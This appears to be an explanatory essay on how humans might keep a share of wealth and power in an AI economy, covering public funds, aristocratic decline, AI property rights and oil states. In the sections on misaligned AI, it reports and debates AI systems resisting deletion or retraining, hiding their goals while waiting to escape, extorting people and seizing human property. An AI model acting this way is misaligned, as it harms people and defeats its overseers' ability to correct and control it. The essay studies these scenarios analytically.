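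A public fund can protect itself better than a small saver, because the law can give it shares in new companies as they appear. Suppose new companies add 5 per cent to the value of the market every year. If the fund receives a single grant of half of every existing company, its stake falls to a third of the market in about eight years and keeps falling. If it instead receives 2.5 per cent of every company's shares each year, the rate in Sam Altman's 2021 plan, and keeps them all, its stake rises towards a third and levels off. A tax on profits has the same advantage, because new companies owe it too. Over several decades, recurring claims like these seem much safer than a single gift, however large.

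### What happened to the aristocrats

In *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, Bond and Morton (2024) tested the usual story of the aristocracy's decline with probate records, which give the value of what a person owned at death. They found that the wealth of hereditary peers began to decline only after the First World War, generations after Britain industrialized, and that it had no link to the price of farmland. Farmland lost almost two thirds of its value in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, so many peers had probably bought other assets by then.

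British peers' relative wealth fell mainly when other rich people's did. The richest 1 per cent of Britons owned about 70 per cent of the country's wealth around 1900 and less than 20 per cent in the early 1980s. Over part of that period the top rate of inheritance tax rose from 20 to 80 per cent. Some of the decline may reflect tax avoidance, since probate records leave out wealth that families put into trusts.

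The average peer's estate fell from over £20 million in the early twentieth century to around £5 million later, in today's money, according to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*. Peers' wealth began to recover in the 1980s. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) found that it returned to Victorian levels in real terms, but not relative to the size of the economy.

British peers therefore illustrate the difference between a share of the economy and a standard of living. They are much weaker evidence that new industries inevitably ruin the old owners, because taxes and two world wars seem to have hurt the peers more. Pessimists can reply that the peers were unusually fortunate. England had only 168 of them in 1707, whereas around 2 per cent of eighteenth-century Europeans were nobles, many of them far from rich. Elsewhere revolutions took the nobles' land, but the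 assumption of peace rules that out here.

The peers could also afford to lose most of what they had. Someone whose fortune shrinks from £20 million to £5 million doesn't need to look for a job. If the bus driver and the payroll clerk lived on claims that paid $90,000 a year, and that income also fell by three quarters, they would have $22,500 a year and no wages to fall back on.

### If AI systems work faithfully for their owners

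Aristocrats owned land, but most engineers and factory managers worked for somebody else. People in an AI economy might not have this problem. If AI systems faithfully serve their owners, people who start with 99 per cent of the capital also have 99 per cent of the new economy's inventors, managers and workers. Even if an AI manager knew far more than the shareholders, it would use that knowledge to make them richer, and AI advisers would find promising start-ups for them.

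Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) states a general version of this idea. Whatever strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use a comparable one and gain about as much. Suppose unaligned AI systems hold 1 per cent of all resources and people with aligned AI systems hold the rest. The people could split into 99 groups, each with 1 per cent, and copy whatever the unaligned systems did. On average, each group would do as well as the unaligned systems, so people would keep 99 per cent.

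This requires aligned AI systems to be as capable as unaligned ones. If aligned systems earned 9 per cent a round while unaligned ones earned 10, the human share would fall only from 99 per cent to 98.99 per cent in the first round. But the difference would compound, and after about 500 rounds people would own only half of everything, even if they lost nothing in other ways. Wei Dai objects that people make mistakes and fail to understand complicated strategies, so an AI system that defers to them will lose to competitors that don't have to. Christiano replies that an owner could give a very broad instruction, such as to make money and ensure that the owner stays in control of it. But he worries that people will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

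Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an argument that, contrary to the pessimists' view, each person's share of total wealth would hardly change. The argument assumes that AI is faithful and that everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser, so everyone earns the same return. The drawback is that the poor would never catch up. The post argues that things are unlikely to turn out so neatly, partly because governments might tax large fortunes.

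Equal returns would keep a person's share of the economy from shrinking only if that person reinvested as much as everyone else. Most families would also rent their AI adviser from a large company, and it might serve that company's interests first. If it did, a family's share could shift to the company's shareholders even while the human share of the economy stayed at 100 per cent.

### Rent, food and energy

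For things in fixed supply, people's standard of living depends on their share of the economy. The peers' wealth recovered in real terms, but it would not buy them a Victorian household, because servants' wages had grown with the economy. Everyone may face the same problem with land. If AI companies compete with people for land, and its price rises as fast as the economy grows, people can buy land only in proportion to their share of total wealth.

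Suppose the household's claims pay $90,000 a year, its rent is $30,000, and other prices stay the same. Its income grows by 8.9 per cent a round and its rent by 10 per cent. After 69 rounds it receives about $32 million and pays $21.5 million in rent. It can still buy a great deal with the remainder, but rent takes two thirds of its income, up from one third. After about 110 rounds the rent exceeds its whole income. The household would presumably have moved somewhere smaller long before then, but it could not keep downsizing indefinitely.

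Data centres could use the farmland people need for food and the energy they need for heating, but AI companies would not necessarily outbid people for either. Building in deserts, at sea or in space might be cheaper than buying suburbs and wheat fields. People also need little food and energy compared with what a very large AI economy would use, so even a small share of the wealth might be enough to buy what they need.

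Owning a home protects a family from rising rents, but not from a land tax. Suppose the site of a small house has room for 300 racks of servers, and a data-centre company would pay $5,000 a year for each rack's space. The land would then have a rental value of $1.5 million a year. A tax of half that value would cost the family $750,000 a year, even though they earn nothing from the land. Economists like land taxes partly because they encourage owners to put land to its most valuable use, which here would mean the family giving up their home to make room for servers.

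Optimists answer that people don't have to produce anything to benefit from growth. They can hold an index fund, whose value should usually rise faster than the tax unless their land is especially scarce. Pessimists doubt that a world of 8 billion people and 8 trillion AI systems would keep the tax that low, since the AI systems could vote for a higher rate. Optimists reply that a tax designed to drive out unproductive owners would set a dangerous precedent for the AI systems, because newer models might later use it against them. This is reasonable, but it would be less reassuring if the AI systems could write the tax to fall only on homes and farms.

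A lot depends on who gets the revenue. If the government divides it equally among people, as Henry George's followers propose, a family whose land has average value gets back at least what it paid. If the government divides it equally among 8 billion people and 8 trillion AI systems, people receive about 0.1 per cent of it.

People could protect themselves by owning the things they fear will become more expensive. Astral Codex Ten predicts that land on Earth will become vastly more valuable if the population grows and spreads into space. A family home gives its owner little claim on AI output, but it may be a better hedge against the cost of living than AI shares. A public fund could also hold housing, farmland and power stations alongside its shares.

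Governments could also reserve land for people by forbidding data centres on it. AI companies would then have no reason to bid for it, and a land tax based on its permitted use would stay low. The cost is what the companies would have paid, which in the example above is $1.5 million a year for each house. That is a lot to give up for one family's home, though a rich enough economy could afford it. The land would stay reserved only as long as the government resisted selling it.

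Another answer is to define the claim as a right to necessities, such as a home of a certain size, enough food and 10,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. The nearest existing proposal is universal basic services, under which the government provides such things directly. Trammell and Ho note that few people propose it, and they compare it to a Nordic welfare state that also covers food and housing. A cash payment that rises with the price of these goods would give people more choice, but it would work only if there were still homes to rent.

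Either promise moves the risk from the household to whoever has to pay. If a fund's wealth grows by 8.9 per cent a round and the cost of housing everyone grows by 10 per cent, the fund will eventually fail just as the household did. Paying for the promise at least partly out of a land tax would be safer, because the tax would raise the most money when housing cost the most.

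## Whether misaligned AI systems would respect human property

Gradual dilution can shrink people's claims on AI output even when the courts work, but misaligned AI systems might stop paying those claims altogether. A company pays dividends because its directors order it to. If they refused, the shareholders could sue, and if the company ignored the judgment, officials could seize its bank account. Once AI systems run the company, the bank and the police, each of these steps depends on them, and owning shares doesn't change their goals. If they can ignore the courts and their goals favor spending the money on something else, a household with $3 million of AI shares is no better off than one with none. A public fund or a tax on AI profits has the same problem, because someone has to collect the money.

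Misaligned AI systems would take human property only if they wanted it, could get away with taking it, and gained more by taking it than by leaving it alone. Optimists mostly dispute the last condition, arguing that even misaligned systems would have their own reasons to respect human property.

Legal ownership of an AI system already doesn't guarantee control of it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites recent tests in which existing systems resisted people's attempts to change their goals.

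### Shares and galaxies

*On Owning Galaxies* (Lermen, 2026) criticizes the belief that people will soon be able to exchange OpenAI shares for moons and galaxies. Galaxies come up because an economy that kept growing would eventually spread into space. Lermen attributes the belief to Dwarkesh Patel and the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, among others, and blames it on a lack of imagination. Lermen objects that these writers worry about dividing the galaxies fairly but assume that property rights will survive superintelligent AI.

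It is hard to see who would enforce such a claim, even if every AI system were aligned. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if somebody conquered an occupied galaxy, the neighbouring galaxies might not find out for millions of years.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, similarly objects to Trammell and Patel's argument that full automation could let inequality grow without limit. He accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but says several of them were left unstated. People must keep owning most of the capital and invest it sensibly in a world full of minds far smarter than their own. Everyone must respect private property however large the fortunes become, and a government must still be able to tax them. Mowshowitz sees no reason to expect all this, and quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who compares such property claims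 to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

Mowshowitz also doubts that giving AI systems property of their own would solve the problem. They would find it hard to do business without property, but if they had it, they would earn the best returns and end up with nearly all the capital. They might also agree among themselves to take the rest if people weren't losing it fast enough.

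None of this proves that property rights would collapse, and Trammell and Patel were asking what would happen if those rights survived. Planning for that case makes sense because it is the only one in which a tax or a dividend matters. But planning for it doesn't make it more likely, and people who are promised AI shares may take that to mean they will be safe.

### What AI systems would have to be aligned to

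Alignment alone wouldn't keep a share valuable. It also matters whose wishes the AI systems follow.

| What the most capable AI systems do | What a share is worth |
|---|---|
| Pursue goals nobody intended, and can ignore the courts | Nothing, unless they gain by paying |
| Obey a few people at one company | Whatever those people choose to pay |
| Try to do what is best for everyone | Perhaps nothing extra, since they might share wealth out by need |
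| Obey the law and their companies' lawful instructions | What the law says it is worth |

Shareholders can rely on their shares only in the last case. An AI system that was kind to everybody might not give someone a galaxy just because they bought OpenAI shares early. Engineers and managers, not shareholders, write the instructions that AI systems follow, and if they secretly built a system that obeyed them alone, they would no longer need investors' money.

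If alignment works at all, there is a decent case for expecting the outcome in the last row. AI companies already train their models to follow written rules, including rules to serve users and stay within the law. Anyone who wanted to add a secret loyalty to the chief executive would need skilled accomplices, any of whom could alert the government. The rules might therefore stay much the same as the systems became more powerful, in which case courts and shares would survive too. But the companies wrote these rules mainly for assistants that answer questions, and an instruction to obey the law is a much weaker safeguard when a system is powerful enough to change the law.

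### Why people and AI systems might fight

Peace might be possible even with misaligned AI systems, if they gained more from trading with people than from attacking them. Salib and Goldstein use game theory to work out when this would be true. They start from current law, under which an AI system is its developer's property. If the system's goals overlap with the developer's by 40 per cent and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent, the developer will want to delete or retrain it. Either would stop the system from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to resist. Governments would then probably help the developer, which gives the system a reason to disable people in general.

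In the model, humans and AI systems each choose whether to attack the other side or ignore it.

| | AI systems attack | AI systems ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| **Humans ignore AI systems** | Humans 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI systems attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If the AI systems don't attack, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better either way, and the AI systems face the same choice. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The result depends only on the order of the payoffs, which reflects the assumptions that the winner can use what the loser would have used, that war destroys a lot, and that it is better to attack than to have to defend.

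The threat of punishment wouldn't deter the AI systems, since they already expect deletion. A legal right not to be deleted might deter them, but only if the payoffs are right. Suppose such a law gives an obedient AI system 1,500 and leaves the humans who use it with 3,500. The system does better by obeying than by attacking, and humans do better by using it than by ignoring it. But if a successful surprise attack had been worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the right would not work, because humans could not give the AI system more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000. The right would also cost the humans who granted it money, so AI systems would expect them to repeal it one day.

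Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A contract not to start a war would be useless, because there might be no court left afterward to enforce it. But a court can enforce small deals, such as one in which an AI system designs a vaccine in return for computing power. In their model each deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals each side has 5,001, more than it could have gained from a surprise attack.

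This calculation values a deal in the distant future as much as a deal today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally only increase the number of deals required, but with a high enough discount no number is enough. If an AI system values each deal 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series of deals is worth only 3,000. Peace is the better choice only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent a deal. With one deal a day, that limit is about 20 per cent a year, which even a fairly impatient system would meet. With one deal a month, it is 0.7 per cent a year. A small chance in every round that people will attack has the same effect as a discount, so the system would have to trust them for a very long time.

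People and AI systems could still fight out of fear, even when both would gain more from peace. Suppose that if people keep the peace, an AI system expects to get 10,000 from a lifetime of trade and 5,000 from attacking. If people attack, it expects to get nothing from trading and 1,000 from attacking. It should trade as long as it thinks people are at least 17 per cent likely to keep the peace. But if a lifetime of trade is worth only 5,001, it must be 99.9 per cent sure that they will. Salib and Goldstein think that legal rights would also help with this problem, by showing AI systems that people intend to trade.

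The model leaves out small thefts, because a player attacks either with everything it has or not at all. Real AI systems might keep trading with people who work and cancel the shares of people who don't. So trade would protect a technician who repairs servers better than a retired bus driver who lives on dividends.

There is some evidence that owning part of an opponent's economy makes people more peaceful. In a randomized experiment that Salib and Goldstein cite, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This is encouraging, but it may not apply to AI systems, because war can hurt Israelis and Palestinians in ways that it can't hurt a system with copies in several countries.

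### If people have nothing left to sell

People can trade with AI systems only if they have something useful to offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could, even if AI systems were better at every job. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she saves money by paying an accountant $300 to do it, because she can earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI system that is short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use all its computing power for more valuable work.

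This argument works for chips because people don't need AI chips to stay alive. They do need energy. If the AI system is short of energy, keeping a human technician fed and warm might take more of it than the system would use to do the repairs itself. The system would then gain by seizing the power stations, and Salib and Goldstein concede that rights to trade wouldn't protect anyone in that case. They suggest that a very capable system might invent a better source of energy, such as fusion power, and go back to being short of chips, but people would have to survive until then.

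People could still sell land and other property after their work had lost its value. That would delay the problem, but once they had sold everything, AI systems would again have no reason to trade with them.

### Bargaining instead of war

Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* applies similar reasoning to the first AI systems that can make long-term plans. Barnett expects some of them to be misaligned but too weak to take over the world. These systems would try to escape or to persuade people to give them legal rights. If people refused, the systems would have a reason to hide their goals.

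An AI system of roughly human ability whose only goal is to make paper clips would risk deactivation if it stole, and once deactivated it would never make another paper clip. If the law let it earn money, it could buy them instead. Barnett cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational enemies go to war because they fail to strike a bargain, not simply because they want different things.

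If a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer any settlement that gives them more. But the terms depend on each side's chance of winning. If AI systems had a 99 per cent chance of winning a war that destroyed 1 per cent of all resources, they could expect 98 per cent and would reject any settlement that gave them less. Bargaining might still prevent the war, but people would keep at most 2 per cent, even if they had owned half of everything beforehand.

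AI systems might also find secret crimes profitable. In a reply to Barnett, a critic imagines a system that could double its wealth by releasing a pandemic, with a 40 per cent chance of getting caught. Even if getting caught would cost it everything, its expected wealth would rise by 20 per cent. People could avoid this by paying the system not to release the pandemic, but that would be extortion, and the system could soon ask for more. Barnett accepts that no law would restrain a system that enjoyed stealing for its own sake, but expects such systems to be rare. The system in the critic's example need not enjoy crime, because a pandemic could also be profitable for a system that only wanted paper clips.

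Patel, who wants to give AI systems a stake in the future, compares human shareholders to pensioners. By Patel's estimate, about 20 per cent of an American's six-figure salary goes to old people through taxes. Few workers would voluntarily give that much to a 70-year-old stranger, but they pay because breaking the law or emigrating would be worse. AI systems might support people for the same reason, provided the tax rate was far below 99 per cent.

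Patel adds that people start out owning the factories, computers and power contracts that AI systems need, so a system that leased these would grow faster than one that built its own from scratch. This seems right for the early years, but AI systems could build their own factories later, and the bus driver and the payroll clerk would need their dividends for decades. One of Patel's readers objects that groups that lose all their economic power rarely keep political power. Pensioners have votes and working relatives, but people might have no similar influence over a government that ran on AI.

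### The fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi gives a reason AI systems might respect human property even if people had no work or military power. Alaskans own roughly $1 trillion of property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and would easily win a war over it. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing. When the Bolsheviks seized Russia's land and factories after 1917, industrial output fell by about 80 per cent, though this was partly due to a civil war.

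Assadi proposes that AI systems with lasting goals should be free to refuse work, earn wages and own property. They would then share the Alaskans' interest in secure ownership. An AI system that helped seize human shares would have to worry that others might later seize its own property.

Suppose AI systems own 95 per cent of all property and people own 5 per cent. Seizing the human share would make the AI systems about 5 per cent richer, but they would lose overall if the seizure frightened other owners so much that all property lost more than 5 per cent of its value. If dilution had already reduced the human share to 0.1 per cent, a fall of just over 0.1 per cent would be enough to make the seizure a net loss. A smaller share therefore gives AI systems less to gain from robbing people, but it also makes people easier to rob, and perhaps so unimportant that robbing them would not frighten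 other owners.

For this to fail, AI systems would need another rule they could all accept about who can own property. Assadi considers three possible rules, which would limit property rights to a single superintelligent system, to systems that are extraordinarily good at cooperating, or to AI systems.

### Property for AI systems only

Mowshowitz thinks that AI systems might adopt a rule that only AI systems can own property. Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, answered a version of this objection on the podcast AXRP in February 2026. Mechanize sells training environments to AI laboratories, so it benefits when they build more capable AI. The host, Daniel Filan, suggested that AI systems could agree to rob only those who do no useful work. Assadi replied that today's useful systems will also become obsolete and live on their savings, like people, so they wouldn't want to establish the principle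 that those who can't work lose everything.

Filan then supposed that the most capable systems did 60 per cent of the work and would never become obsolete, while weaker systems did the other 40 per cent and people did nothing. Assadi thought the weaker systems would see the robbery of humans as a warning, and might strike or demand higher pay. Filan pointed out that the strong systems could destroy the weak ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, which no human conqueror could do with captured land. Assadi said the weak systems could threaten to destroy those computers first, and that the strong systems might also need small, cheap ones for repetitive jobs and would have to rebuild them.

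This is a reasonable argument against robbing the weaker AI systems. It protects people only if the weaker systems believe that their fate depends on how the strong ones treat people, and the historical evidence for that is mixed. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted wealthy Jewish merchants and confiscated their assets. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business in Portugal because they couldn't recover loans from people in prison. This was roughly the effect that Assadi predicts, but it didn't stop the Inquisition.

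People's treatment of animals is even less encouraging. If we expect stronger beings to arrive, we could try to set a good example by treating pigs better. Filan noted that even most people who work on AI risk aren't vegetarians. Assadi answered that animals can't understand a trade or respect anyone else's rights, whereas people can do both. AI systems will also know from the start that more capable ones are coming, while most people have never considered that stronger beings might arrive. Still, Assadi wondered aloud whether to become a vegetarian again.

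Filan also worried that one theft could lead to more. If each of 200 independent AI systems had a 0.5 per cent chance of trying to seize human property, the chance that at least one tried would be 63 per cent. If that system succeeded, the others would have less reason to hold back. Assadi agreed that this was concerning, but thought the other systems might stop the thief to protect their own property. This would work only if they were willing to take losses in a fight over human property.

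### One dominant system

If a single system could run the whole economy by itself, the fear of being next wouldn't protect human property, because the system would have no trading partners to frighten and no rivals who might copy its example. Assadi puts the chance that AI software will rapidly improve itself into something like this at 5 to 10 per cent, and says that property rights wouldn't help much if it did. Salib and Goldstein say the same of any system powerful enough to defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself.

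A society of many AI systems could have the same effect if its members cooperated perfectly. Assadi doubts that they would, because each would have reasons to hide what it could do and might be unable to commit to keeping its promises. They could jointly build another AI system to enforce their agreements, but one of them might plant a hidden flaw in it.

These doubts apply best to systems built by different companies. A million agents might all be copies of one model. Salib and Goldstein, whose game has only one AI player, think copies with identical goals might act as a single decision-maker. A copy that cared only about the shared goal would have little reason to worry about which copy held the money. People would benefit from Assadi's argument only in an economy where no single model, counting all its copies, did most of the work.

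Assadi guessed on AXRP that the chance of a disaster such as human extinction or enslavement was 5 to 10 per cent if AI systems had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they did not. Assadi is one of the more optimistic participants in the debate, yet even a 5 per cent risk is very high for an asset that is supposed to replace a family's wages for life.

### Tasmanians, Cherokees and retired shareholders

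Pessimists often compare the arrival of powerful AI to the arrival of Europeans in places with much weaker armies. Assadi replies that conquerors rarely took everything. Some Indian royal families kept their lands throughout British rule, and the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility.

The Tasmanians are the exception that Assadi takes most seriously. After the sea cut their island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, they gradually lost much of their technology. When British settlers arrived around 1800, the Tasmanians had no government they could negotiate with. The settlers killed many Tasmanians and sent the survivors to a penal colony, where nearly all of them died. In Assadi's view, this happened because the gap in technology was enormous and the two groups had never shared a system of property. If AI systems develop gradually inside human economies, they will begin under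 our laws. Assadi compares humans in that case to a man selling ice cream on a beach. Amazon doesn't take his stall, even though it is far better organised than he is and he may never understand how it works.

The Cherokees are a harder case for this argument. President Thomas Jefferson encouraged them to take up modern farming, so that they would need less land and the United States could obtain the rest. They took up farming and adopted a government similar to the American one. Settlers invaded their land anyway, and under President Andrew Jackson the government broke its treaties and removed them to what is now Oklahoma. Assadi thinks Jackson made a serious mistake, because other tribes then had good reason not to trust the United States and fought harder.

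Removing the Cherokees was perhaps a mistake, but the United States could bear the consequences. White Americans went on buying land and building factories, apparently without worrying that the government would treat them the same way. People seem to be good at distinguishing themselves from the victims, and AI systems could easily distinguish themselves from humans. Assadi also accepts that Jefferson's gentler policy, which still used pressure to take most of the land, made economic sense. So AI systems might rationally take much of what people own, though not all of it.

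Retired shareholders are the optimists' best example. Many of them do no work and couldn't defend their property by force, but companies still pay their dividends. Some of the reasons might carry over to AI systems. Workers expect to live on savings themselves one day, much as AI systems might expect to become obsolete, and a company that cheated its retired shareholders would struggle to find new ones. The reasons that might not carry over are that retired people vote, their children work in the courts and the companies, and almost everyone involved is human. The Cherokees had few of these protections, and they lost their land despite their treaties.

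### Paying for alignment

Even if ownership couldn't restrain misaligned AI systems, it might make them less likely. Assadi argues that giving AI systems a right to wages would give developers a commercial reason to solve alignment. If an AI system could keep its pay, its developer would recover the cost of training only by building a system that wanted to hand the money over, so a developer that neglected alignment would lose money. At present, much of the danger from a misaligned system falls on outsiders. On AXRP, Assadi recalled a debate in Virginia's legislature after Nat Turner's slave rebellion in the 1830s. Someone in the debate compared owning slaves to running a tiger farm, which might be profitable for the owner but was dangerous for the neighbours.

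A misaligned system could hand over its pay for years while waiting for a chance to escape, and it would look like a success to its developer. If alignment proved too hard, companies might stop building such systems because they couldn't expect to be paid back. Assadi accepts that the proposal would then work as a kind of pause on AI development.

Public ownership could also pay for safety research. If Senator Sanders's fund really could pay out $350 billion a year, 1 per cent of that would provide $3.5 billion for researchers who don't depend on AI companies for their salaries. Anthropic's co-founders could also fund such researchers with some of the equity they have pledged to charity, which is worth roughly $112 billion.

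Any such money would have to arrive before the AI systems it was meant to make safe. A company that had signed the windfall clause would owe nothing until its profits were enormous, and by then its AI systems might be able to ignore the contract. A public fund that already held shares and was free to sell some could start paying researchers this year.

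## Whether a share of the income limits concentration of power

Suppose AI systems follow the law and their owners' instructions exactly, and every citizen of a country receives an equal AI dividend of $30,000 a year. A bus driver, a payroll clerk and their child together receive $90,000, which is what the two adults used to earn. Suppose also that one government office decides what the country's AI systems do, from running hospitals to watching protesters, and can halve anybody's dividend.

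Incomes can be equal even when one office has power over everyone's livelihood. In this country they are perfectly equal, so the Gini coefficient is 0. If the office halves the dividends of the half of the population that voted against it, the coefficient rises to only about 0.17, compared with 0.42 for American incomes today. If the threat alone keeps people quiet, the office never has to carry it out and the coefficient stays at 0.

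When the two adults had jobs, a politician who wanted to punish them would have needed their employers' help, and the adults could have looked for other work. A reader of Astral Codex Ten worries that once people have no labour to withdraw, nothing will stop a government from halving the basic income of anyone with the wrong politics. Another reader replies that if the present political order survives, citizens can vote themselves an income, and if it doesn't, nobody's shares are safe either. The reply is fair, but it depends on elections still working as they do now when the government no longer needs voters for anything else.

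### Why governments might stop needing people

The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, gives two reasons why governments and companies look after ordinary people. People bring in money as workers and taxpayers. They can also threaten those in power, by voting them out or revolting. A government that lives on income tax gains when its citizens earn more, so it builds schools and roads and runs honest courts. Educated citizens with savings are then better able to demand things the government would rather not give them.

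If AI does the work, governments get their revenue from AI companies instead of workers. Educating people then no longer increases tax revenue, and strikes no longer do much economic damage. Drago and Laine apply this even to jobs people would prefer humans to do. Parents may want a human teacher, but a government that gains nothing from educated workers has less reason to pay for one. They also expect competition between countries to discourage generous payments, because a country that taxed its AI companies to fund a basic income might fall behind one that didn't.

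*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes a broader version of the argument. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they run on people's work. Ordinary competition could lead each of them to rely on AI instead, without a coup or a rogue AI system. These changes would reinforce one another. For example, AI companies that no longer needed workers could spend more on lobbying, and a government that no longer needed taxpayers would have less reason to resist the lobbyists.

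The loss of human soldiers and officials may matter more than the loss of taxpayers. A president who wants to ignore an election result today needs thousands of people to go along with it, and some of them will refuse. AI systems that obeyed the president would remove that obstacle, but ones that obeyed the law might be a stronger obstacle than people are, so a lot depends on who writes their instructions.

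Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic, because old institutions have adapted well. The people who wrote American laws in the 1780s never imagined a company like Apple, yet the government still governs it. One of Patel's readers replies that workers have mattered enormously to the economy throughout that time, so the government has always needed them as a base of power. The government's control over Apple is therefore poor evidence about a period when it no longer needs workers.

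The bargaining-power argument is strongest for dictatorships and the distant future. In a democracy, politicians want votes even from people who pay no tax, which is one reason pensioners do so well. The argument also assumes that the powerful hand out the dividend, whereas people who owned their shares securely could use the income to pay for lawyers, newspapers and political parties. But that income protects them only if their opponents can't take it away.

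### What oil did to democracy

Some governments already get most of their revenue from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them sell oil. Oil provides about 75 per cent of the Saudi government's revenue and about 30 per cent of Norway's, according to Drago and Laine. Taxes on companies made up 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether that share rises towards the levels oil provides in the oil states, as a sign that their prediction is coming true.

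Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997, using 2,183 observations, each covering one state in one year. Each state had a score from 0 (least democratic) to 10 (most democratic). Ross tested whether fuel exports, as a percentage of national output, predicted the score five years later. He controlled for the state's income, its earlier score, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

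Each extra percentage point of output that came from fuel exports lowered the score by about 0.035. For a country like Kuwait or Nigeria, where fuel exports were around 45 per cent of output, that comes to 1.6 points, enough to cancel the democratic benefit of a fivefold rise in income. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect.

Ross offers three explanations. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, so people have less reason to demand a say. It can also spend more on soldiers and police. And oil can make a country rich without the education and specialised jobs that help workers stand up to their rulers. All three could apply to AI, perhaps the third most of all. But the link between taxes and representation is disputed. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxation in the Middle East had led to revolts but not to pressure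 for democracy.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) disagreed with Ross's conclusion. Kuwait and Denmark differ in much more than oil, so when researchers compare countries, the effect of another difference can look like an effect of oil. Haber and Menaldo collected data covering 1800 to 2006 and compared each country with itself at other times, which removes the influence of anything about the country that stays the same. They found no tendency for countries to become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil.

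A footnote in Ross's own paper supports them. When Ross compared each country with itself over time, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. But a country whose system of government never changes provides no information in this kind of test, and nearly every Middle Eastern government had been authoritarian since independence. The test may therefore miss a real effect, because it can't use the most important cases.

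The causation may also run the other way. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) summarises work by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, who argue that conflict and bad institutions make countries dependent on their resources. Factory owners flee a civil war, but the oil stays in the ground, so a badly governed country is left with little else to sell.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross reexamine the data of Haber and Menaldo, who had assumed that the effect of oil was the same for two hundred years. Andersen and Ross accept that oil may have done no harm before the 1970s, but find that it has clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. They attribute the change to governments in developing countries, which in the 1970s captured profits that had mostly gone to foreign companies.

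This version of the finding should worry supporters of public funds, because it suggests that the damage from oil came after the state got the money. But the finding is about dictatorships that stayed dictatorships, and whether AI revenue would do the same damage depends partly on what a country is like beforehand. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most states became less democratic after discovering oil but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil. Latin America is also an exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports that the region's oil-rich countries have been more democratic than their neighbours and that its dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies.

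The evidence is fairly reassuring about the next decade or two in an established democracy, but less so about a world in which AI has replaced most workers. Oil states still have reasons to invest in people, because they need them to fight, govern and treat the sick, and because they know the oil will run out and they will need other industries. AI could remove both reasons. On the other hand, an oil state usually controls its oilfields, while AI companies compete with one another and can move abroad, so a government might never collect enough from them to fund itself.

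Governments with similar oil income can treat their people very differently. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths were still 109 per 1,000 in 2010. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did.

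Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would keep a ruler sharing the income from AI. A ruler who shares out of fear can stop when the fear passes, and cheap armed drones and constant surveillance would make a revolt much less frightening. They conclude that a country probably has to be a democracy before AI replaces its workers for its people to share in the gains.

### Who controls a company that everyone owns

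Shares could give people control that doesn't depend on their work, but in practice, owners who each hold a tiny fraction of a company have very little control over it. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932) that as shareholding in large American corporations spread, managers came to run companies they mostly didn't own.

Suppose Americans own half of an AI company in equal parts and its managers waste $1 billion. The waste costs each American about $1.50. Few people would read the accounts to save that much, and one vote in 340 million wouldn't change the outcome. Universal basic capital would therefore leave managers with most of the power unless people pooled their votes in a fund.

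Even a fund would have little power if its shares carried no votes, or if founders could outvote it, as they can at Meta and Anthropic. Some control can also rest with people who are not supposed to care mainly about profit, such as Anthropic's trustees or the non-profit parent that appoints OpenAI's board. Such power can be fragile. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which answered to no shareholder, used its legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and the company couldn't function without its engineers, so he was back as chief executive within five days.

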